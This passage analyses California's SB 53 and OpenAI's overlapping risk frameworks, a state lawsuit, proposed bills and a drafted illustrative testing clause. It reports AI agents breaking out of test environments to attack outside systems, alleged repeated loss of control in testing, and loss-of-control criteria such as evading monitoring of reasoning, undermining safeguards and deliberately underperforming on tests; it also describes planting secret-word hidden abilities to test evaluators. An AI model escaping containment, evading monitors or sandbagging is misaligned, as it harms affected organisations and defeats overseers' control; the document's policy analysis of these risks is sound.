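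OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally without publishing them in its reports, and outsiders can't tell whether it did. The framework commits the company to documenting the "results" of its risk assessment in a report, which it equates with the transparency report that SB 53 requires developers to publish. The Midas Project can argue that a tier is one of those results. OpenAI can answer that the law requires a summary, which needn't include every label that staff used.

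OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53 and pointed to the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. OpenAI had assessed the three models against the older framework and rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity.

This reply is stronger than it looks because the two documents share much of their wording, but whether it works depends on the kind of risk.

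| Risk in the newer framework | Nearest rating in the Preparedness Framework | Does the older rating supply the tier? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | High closely matches tier 2; Critical matches tier 3 almost word for word | Yes, in substance |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | High and Critical match tiers 2 and 3 for biological and chemical threats | Mostly; nuclear and radiological threats have no rating |
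| Harmful manipulation | None | There are no tiers to assign |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement covers part of it | No |

For cyberattacks, then, the missing tier is close to a clerical omission, because anyone who reads that Astra is Critical can find the same words under tier 3. This also weakens any argument that tiers were not "practicable" for that model, since OpenAI had applied an almost identical test under another name.

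The Midas Project says that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control. OpenAI studies related abilities, such as undermining safeguards or deliberately doing badly on tests, but these are research categories without High or Critical levels. The newer framework has three tiers for loss of control, and a model reaches tier 2 if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection even when the company monitors its reasoning. After July, outsiders wanted to see a model's loss-of-control rating more than any other. But OpenAI calls most of these tiers "exploratory", which makes it easier to argue that it was too early to assign one.

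If the state agreed with the Midas Project, it would have to decide how many violations there were. Three models, each missing an assignment in three existing sets of tiers, make nine missing assignments. At up to $1 million per violation, the maximum penalty would be $9 million if each missing assignment counted, or $3 million if a court counted by release.

The dispute shows what can go wrong when a company keeps two overlapping documents. OpenAI published its ratings under the Preparedness Framework, which it treats as voluntary, and published none under the document that California can enforce. It can partly answer a complaint about a missing tier by pointing to the real assessment under the Preparedness Framework, and partly answer a complaint that it broke that framework by saying that its legal commitments are in the other document.

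The February case would look different today because the disputed sentence about misalignment safeguards is in the older Preparedness Framework and has no equivalent in the Frontier Governance Framework. An attorney general who wanted to enforce it would first have to establish that the Preparedness Framework is also legally binding.

Keeping two documents can also hurt the company. Critics can take the stricter sentence from each, and employees have to remember two scales for the same danger. One line in the newer framework stating that High counts as tier 2 and Critical as tier 3 would have answered most of the September allegation in advance.

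Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher describes the legal document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations tied to them, and predicts that other companies will do the same. A company that missed a tier in such a document would be unlikely to face consequences, because so little depends on the tier. OpenAI's possible lapse, by contrast, concerned a step that its framework ties to a release decision.

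### November: California sues under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He is seeking civil penalties, an injunction and abatement (an order to remove a danger to the public). The complaint's allegations rest on "information and belief", and OpenAI has not yet had a chance to contest them in court.

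The state alleges that the July attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It describes other incidents, including attacks on foreign government databases and on OpenAI's own systems. It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The caption cites the state's unfair-competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance provision of the Civil Code. To prove a nuisance, the state has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the safe use of computer networks. It doesn't have to show a false statement or a broken promise. This standard is very open-ended, and the drafters of the Civil Code didn't have AI agents in mind.

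The deception allegations concern OpenAI's assurances about its development work. According to the complaint, the company told the public that it conducted experimental testing under strict control and constant oversight. The company also said it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and test environments secure enough to prevent models from breaking out. The attorney general calls these statements misleading and alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies.

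Some of these assurances would be easier to disprove than others. "Appropriate" safeguards could mean almost anything, and a court might treat the phrase much as the judge in the SolarWinds case treated a "commitment to high security". Constant oversight is a factual claim, and if OpenAI learned of a two-and-a-half-day attack from its victim, the state has good evidence that oversight was not constant. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published two months before the break-in, makes an even more specific claim: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." That sentence comes from a list of measures against insider threats, so OpenAI could say that it describes how model weights are protected, not the conditions of every test.

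That sentence raises the question of why the state didn't lead with SB 53, which bans false statements about managing catastrophic risk and penalises a large developer for departing from its framework. The complaint's caption and introduction don't mention SB 53, but the state may still be relying on it. The unfair-competition law also covers breaches of other statutes, so the detailed counts could rely on a breach of SB 53 without the caption citing it. The choice of defendants is a weak hint that SB 53 isn't central. The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, whereas the company's framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53. But the state also sued 100 unnamed defendants and can add the subsidiary later.

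The older laws have practical advantages. Lawyers know how courts interpret them, and the state can avoid being the first to argue over which OpenAI document is its framework. Abatement could also force OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53's remedy is a penalty. The penalties under the older laws may also be larger. The unfair-competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would match SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation. Courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person misled, and OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users.

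The choice of claims therefore somewhat supports the view that SB 53 is too narrow, at least for incidents that injure nobody. An old, very general law covered conduct that the newer, more specific SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report. This doesn't show that OpenAI complied with SB 53 or that the statute can't be enforced. The injury requirement applies to the duty to report, not to the duties to follow a published framework and describe it honestly. The state can still bring claims under those provisions, and the suit's introduction doesn't concern the missing tiers or the February dispute.

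The lawsuit also shows how the narrow reporting duty made it harder for the state to get information. If none of the 80 losses of control injured anyone, SB 53's category for such events would not have required OpenAI to report any of them. The attorney general had to subpoena the information. He alleges that OpenAI responded with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this alleged obstruction as central to the case.

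Johnson asked OpenAI for comment on the suit and reported that it did not reply. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

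## Late 2026: proposals for stricter common wording, with one clause worked through

In August 2026, almost three months before California sued it, OpenAI asked the state to make SB 53 stricter. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company proposed extending the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation, the stage at which its own models had broken into Hugging Face. The legislature was in the last days of its session and did not change SB 53. Governor Newsom published much broader recommendations on 18 November, and legislators introduced bills to carry out many of them on 7 December.

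### The words each proposal would change

The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), summarises a report by a state agency that four outside experts advised. Lost Coast Outpost (2026) gives more detail in *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026) is a page on the main bill, AB 1. OpenAI restated its request in September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), an essay by its chief global affairs officer.

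| | SB 53 today | OpenAI's request | November recommendations | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties before release | A framework that covers internal use | Monitoring during training and evaluation | Independent testing at every stage | Risk assessment before internal use |
| Incidents | Four kinds, two of which require death or injury | Getting past another organisation's security | A wider range | Adds loss-of-control events like those of the summer |
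| Deadline for a report | 15 days | "Prompt" notice | 48 hours | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| Routine outside checks | None | Supports them, preferably under federal law | Licensed verifiers, perhaps assigned by the state | Evaluators assigned by the state and embedded in the company |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | Emergency shutdown | Emergency orders |

OpenAI's wording changed between August and September. The August version covered conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. An agent that wiped a hospital's backups without reading them might fall outside that. In September, Lehane wrote of models that "materially access, alter, or destroy" another organisation's protected systems or information, which would cover the backups. But the September duty is to notify the affected parties. In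 July the affected party already knew, and the state is the one that had to use subpoenas. (Lehane also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents, without yet defining them.)

AB 1 would also change who is covered. In *RTFB*, a close reading of the new bills, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that it would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the EU's figure, so some models that California's law doesn't currently cover would be covered in both California and the EU. The bill defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. This would include a start-up with billions in funding and little revenue, which SB 53 can't currently penalise.

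A power to cap recursive self-improvement is harder to word. The governor's announcement describes a model that can design its own successor "without human input". A developer could have one engineer approve each design and say that the definition didn't apply. Lehane writes that the fully autonomous kind "is not happening today", so a cap limited to that kind would not yet apply to any developer.

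Another of the December bills, SB 27, would regulate computing power instead. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing resources, and independent evaluators would verify the reports (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). According to Newsweek, the state's Office of Emergency Services could limit the resources that go to frontier research and set a minimum share for reducing risk.

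Computing power is easier to count than autonomy, but a limit expressed as a share of a developer's total lets research grow whenever the total grows. Suppose Example Labs has 100,000 chips and may use 40 percent of them, or 40,000, for research. If it buys another 50,000 chips to serve customers, its allowance rises to 60,000, so research can grow by half without a breach. Mowshowitz reports doubts about such caps even among people who like the rest of the package. He endorses the bill anyway because he thinks self-improvement could begin within a year, and says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier.

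The recommendation that the state set baseline standards is the biggest departure from SB 53, which lets each developer write its own. Eight days before the governor's announcement, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report led by Scott Singer on making the existing approach work. It lists "how detailed frontier AI frameworks should be" among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years, and it treats SB 53 chiefly as a way to generate evidence for later policy.

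If that is the purpose, the important detail is what developers did and found, and a state can ask for that without asking for more promises. If a company only has to record each test it chooses to run, after running it, its lawyers have much less reason to remove detail from the framework. But records alone don't make anyone test well, so a baseline is still needed.

### Who may check: SB 813 and AB 1405

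California passed two laws about AI assessors in 2026 before deciding what they should assess. AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors who assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an early version that already made the Government Operations Agency responsible for enrolling auditors.

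SB 813 concerns a more specialised group, "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise in assessing a model's risks and choosing how to assess them. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the same agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating these organizations and the procedures for removing them. Illinois' first audits are due that year, so the criteria could be useful there too. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result.

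The law doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, a status close to that of the European Code. The agency must also, where practicable, accept reports that a company prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. Few of the texts on frontier AI provide for this kind of mutual acceptance of evidence.

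SB 813's definition of a verifier may cause trouble. The bill defines a verifier as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts audits of compliance with state law, but a later section says that a verifier needn't conduct such audits. The definition therefore excludes a group that only tests models for dangerous abilities, even though the later section would allow it. The agency can probably settle this in its criteria.

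Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis from July, describes an earlier version of the bill, in which a seven-member commission would have published a minimum standard and an advanced one. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for fields from health care to transport, and that the bill didn't specify whether the standards would go through the state's normal rulemaking process. The final act has no commission and no safety standard for models. Two months later, the November recommendations called for the state to set such a standard.

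According to the committee's analysis, the Obernolte-Trahan draft in Congress contains a version of the same idea. It would require a large developer to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year to check compliance and the "adequacy" of the framework. Checking adequacy would let the verifier fail a company whose commitments were too weak, even if the company had kept them, which an auditor in Illinois can't do. The full title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill text from July, also includes "Independent Evaluation".

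### Objections

Cost is the simplest objection. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a clause-by-clause critique of the federal blueprint that OpenAI published in June, compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth at the point where a start-up tries to reach the frontier. If verification costs $5 million a year, that is 5 percent of a $100 million research budget but only 0.05 percent of a $10 billion one. One of the November recommendations would add to the cost by funding a public computing cluster through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, so a company that paid for more checking would also pay a larger surcharge.

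There are also too few people to do the checking. In a letter on AB 1405, the Chamber and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent". They have an interest in saying so, but evaluators also have concerns. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers who invite them in. Having the state assign evaluators, as AB 1 proposes, would ease that pressure but not the shortage. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier developers, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. That seems right for the most sensitive tests, if the government can hire the staff, which Europe's AI Office has found difficult.

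Others fear that the law will lock in the wrong requirements too early. Waiting is dangerous too, so Carnegie's report calls the choice an "evidence dilemma". Definitions are a particular problem. Khan points out that Congress passed a cyber incident reporting law in 2022, and that four years later the incidents it covers still had no settled definition. OpenAI's blueprint relies on "severe risk" in several places without defining it.

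The objection about power over speech and research applies to some of these proposals much more than others. American courts are wary of laws that make companies state opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech. A duty to record whether a model can help make a nerve agent is legally safer because it requires a test result. A duty to report on "harmful manipulation" could be closer to the California law.

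A shutdown order raises a different concern, because it could take away a tool that millions of people use to write and do research. According to Lost Coast Outpost, the recommended power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself. AB 1 would allow emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident, and Newsweek reports that these orders could suspend a model's training, use or release. The bill also widens the definition of such an incident. If the orders depend on that definition, each event added for reporting purposes also becomes a possible ground for a shutdown. Companies should report a model that escapes a test and does nothing else, but the escape may not justify switching off a product. Separate definitions for reporting and shutdown, a short time limit on orders, and quick review by a judge would solve this.

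### Three layers

Much of the argument about lock-in concerns where a requirement sits. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom sponsored SB 813, says in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* that verifiers let oversight keep up "instead of freezing a single test into law". Layered drafting does something similar within the text. The statute sets a duty that should hold for years, such as "test every covered model before use". An annex sets the measurable details, such as which abilities to test for and how well, and an expert body can revise it without a vote in the legislature. A default applies if the annex lapses or the body fails to act.

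Europe already has the first two layers in its AI Act and Code. They work only if companies can't easily capture the expert body, since it will hear most often from the companies that know the most about the subject. For example, SB 813's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies. Khan argues that a body revising binding requirements needs public notice and comment, a stated reason for each change, and some insulation from those it regulates. These steps take months, and an annex loses much of its advantage over a statute if it takes a year to change.

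Drafters tend to neglect the default, the rule that applies when a deadline is missed, though it determines who gains from delay. OpenAI's blueprint would require a federal evaluation before release but let the developer go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline. If the agency could finish 12 evaluations a year and developers released 20 models, eight would be released without evaluation, and anyone who wanted fewer evaluations could get them by keeping the agency's budget small. Under the opposite default, which forbids any release without a current annex, a deadlocked committee could ban new models by accident. A better default keeps the old annex in force and adds a modest burden, so that developers and regulators both have a reason to finish the revision.

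### One clause, step by step

Suppose a framework contains the sentence "We evaluate our models before deployment, as appropriate." The steps below turn it into a clause that a regulator could enforce. The resulting clause is an illustration that no developer or regulator has adopted.

"We" becomes "Example Labs, Inc. and every company it controls". A regulator now knows whom to pursue, and the company can't release an untested model through a subsidiary. But Example Labs loses some freedom in how it grows, because the next model from any start-up it buys must also meet the clause.

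The trigger changes from "deployment" to "first use", meaning when a model first does any work other than being tested, inside or outside the company. This covers the weeks or months when staff use a model before its public release. It also means researchers can no longer hand a promising model to colleagues the same afternoon. Because a training run produces many intermediate versions, the annex has to say which ones count. Here it uses 10^25 operations and then every doubling of effective compute, a trigger that METR's example framework also uses. These changes still wouldn't have covered the July break-in, because those models were being tested, so the annex also needs a rule about the test environment.

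Next, "evaluate, as appropriate" becomes "test for every capability listed in Part A of the annex". Two companies' results will then cover the same dangers, and anyone with the record can see whether a test is missing. Whoever writes the list, rather than the company, now decides which tests are appropriate, so Example Labs will sometimes have to run a test that its staff are sure is pointless.

The level of performance is the hardest part. A minimum number of expert hours is easy to verify, but bad testers can spend 100 hours finding nothing. The example clause instead requires a test of the testers' method. A verifier trains a reference model to hide ten abilities unless the user types a secret word, and the testers, who don't know the word, must bring out at least nine. A method that finds each hidden ability 95 percent of the time passes about 91 percent of the time, while one that finds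 each ability 70 percent of the time passes only about 15 percent of the time. This gives a regulator evidence of the method's quality, but a good method will sometimes fail by chance, and testers may get better at finding planted abilities than natural ones.

If the testers can try three times and report only the best attempt, the weak method's chance of passing at least once rises to 38 percent, so the record must include failed attempts. Its conclusions should also be statements that are either true or false, like the claims in the safety cases that Lee and colleagues describe. "The model can't complete any listed attack without human help" would qualify, unlike "the model is safe enough." But staff may write less candidly when a regulator can read everything. Confidentiality helps with that, and California already exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from its public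 records law, according to the California Legislature's digest of *SB 53*.

A deadline of 14 days before outside release gives the company time to act on a bad result and the regulator time to ask for the record. It also keeps the company from selling a finished model for two weeks, while a competitor under another law may already be selling one. For internal use, the example clause requires only that the tests be finished first, because a two-week wait at every doubling would slow research a great deal.

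The clause needs an exception because delay can be dangerous. If attackers have found a way around a model's safeguards, Example Labs should be able to switch to a repaired version that night. The exception covers only this case, requires notice within 24 hours and expires after 14 days, so the regulator can count how often the company uses it. A company with another good reason to act quickly, such as an epidemic, would have to wait or break the clause.

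Finally, a change clause stops the company from dropping a test on the eve of a release, which SB 53 arguably allows. Example Labs must publish any change 30 days ahead, and the old text continues to govern models already in testing. It gives up the ability to correct its own mistakes quickly, including rules that turn out to be useless. Here is the whole text:

> Illustration: testing before first use
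>
> 1. "The Developer" means Example Labs, Inc. and every company it controls.
> 2. Before first use of a covered model, the Developer must test it for every capability listed in Part A of the annex. First use is when the model first does any work other than being tested, inside or outside the Developer.
> 3. Each test must meet the standard in Part B.
> 4. The Developer must record the version tested, the methods, all results including failed attempts, and its conclusions and reasons. It must keep the record for five years and give the regulator a full copy within five working days of a request.
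> 5. The Developer must finish the tests and the record before first use, and at least 14 days before giving anyone outside the Developer access to the model for any purpose except testing.
> 6. To stop an attack that has already begun, the Developer may replace a model with an untested version. It must tell the regulator within 24 hours which tests are missing, and finish them within 14 days or withdraw the version.
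> 7. The Developer may change paragraphs 1 to 6 only by publishing the new text and its reasons 30 days in advance. The old text governs any model whose tests have begun.
> 8. Only the annex board, which the regulator appoints, may change the annex. It must invite public comment for 30 days and publish its reasons.
> 9. The annex expires two years after its last full review. After that, its final version still applies, but a designated verifier must also confirm in writing before each outside release that the tests can still detect the listed capabilities.
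>
> Annex, Part A. The capabilities are helping a novice make a chemical or biological weapon, attacking computer networks without human direction, and evading the Developer's monitoring.
>
> Part B. The testers' method must have brought out at least nine of ten abilities that a verifier hid in a reference model. Testers must work with the model's safeguards off, in an environment with no connection to outside networks.
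>
> Part C. A covered model is one trained with more than 10^25 operations. It counts as a new model each time its effective compute doubles.

The clause has no penalty of its own. If Example Labs is a large developer and puts the text in its framework, California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a breach. A legislature that copied the text would have to add a penalty and replace paragraph 7, since companies can't amend statutes. The clause also doesn't cover what the company must do if a model fails, so a second clause about release is needed.

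The last step is a table that tells each regulator which of its own terms the clause corresponds to.

| Term in the clause | California | European Union | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | "Large frontier developer" | "Provider" | The clause names the company, so its revenue doesn't matter |
| Covered model | "Frontier model", above 10^26 operations | "General-purpose AI model with systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 | The clause uses the lower figure |
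| First use | "Deploy", or extensive internal use | "Placing on the market"; the Code also covers development | The clause covers any internal work |
| Listed capability | A source of "catastrophic risk" | A source of "systemic risk" | The EU's list is longer, so the company must assess manipulation separately |
| Record | Evidence for the transparency report | Evidence for the Model Report | Each law sets the contents and date of its own report |
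| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services; the attorney general sues | AI Office; the Commission imposes fines | The company must answer each one separately |

With the table, Example Labs can run one set of tests and use the record in both places. The table also makes it harder for the company to give one regulator a narrower definition of a word than it gave the other. The table needs maintenance, though. If AB 1 passes as introduced, the entries on developers and covered models will both be out of date.

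### A model that never stops learning

This clause is written as if training always ends before use begins. Suppose Example Labs launches a model that learns every night from that day's work with customers. Training it before launch took 3 × 10^25 operations, and each night adds another 10^23.

The company tests the model properly before launch. Under Part C, it becomes a new model when its effective compute doubles, which takes 300 nights if the algorithms stay the same. If the model picked up a dangerous skill from a chemical company's work on night 40, the clause would require no test for more than eight months. Lee and colleagues explain that this problem is general because older safety cases assume engineers can freeze a system once they have approved it, while developers discover what an AI model can do only after training.

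The annex board can fix part of this without the legislature. It could amend Part C to count a model that learns in use as new every 30 days. That might take three months, including drafting and the comment period, compared with a year or more for a statute.

But paragraph 5 still requires 14 days between the end of testing and outside access, and the board can't change that, so what the model learned each night could no longer go straight to customers. Example Labs could let a private copy learn, test it each month and release it two weeks later. Customers would then always have a model at least two weeks behind the private copy, and the product would lose much of its appeal. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how quickly such models pick up dangerous skills, which nobody could have known when drafting the clause. Moving the 14 days into the annex would let the board adjust the wait,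 but it would also give developers a reason to lobby for a shorter one.

One more sentence would help during the months before the board acts: "If a model can change after its tests in a way the annex does not address, the Developer must tell the regulator before first use." Example Labs would then have to report the nightly learning before launch. The regulator couldn't forbid the launch under this sentence alone, but the board could start work 40 nights before the model learned anything about chemistry.
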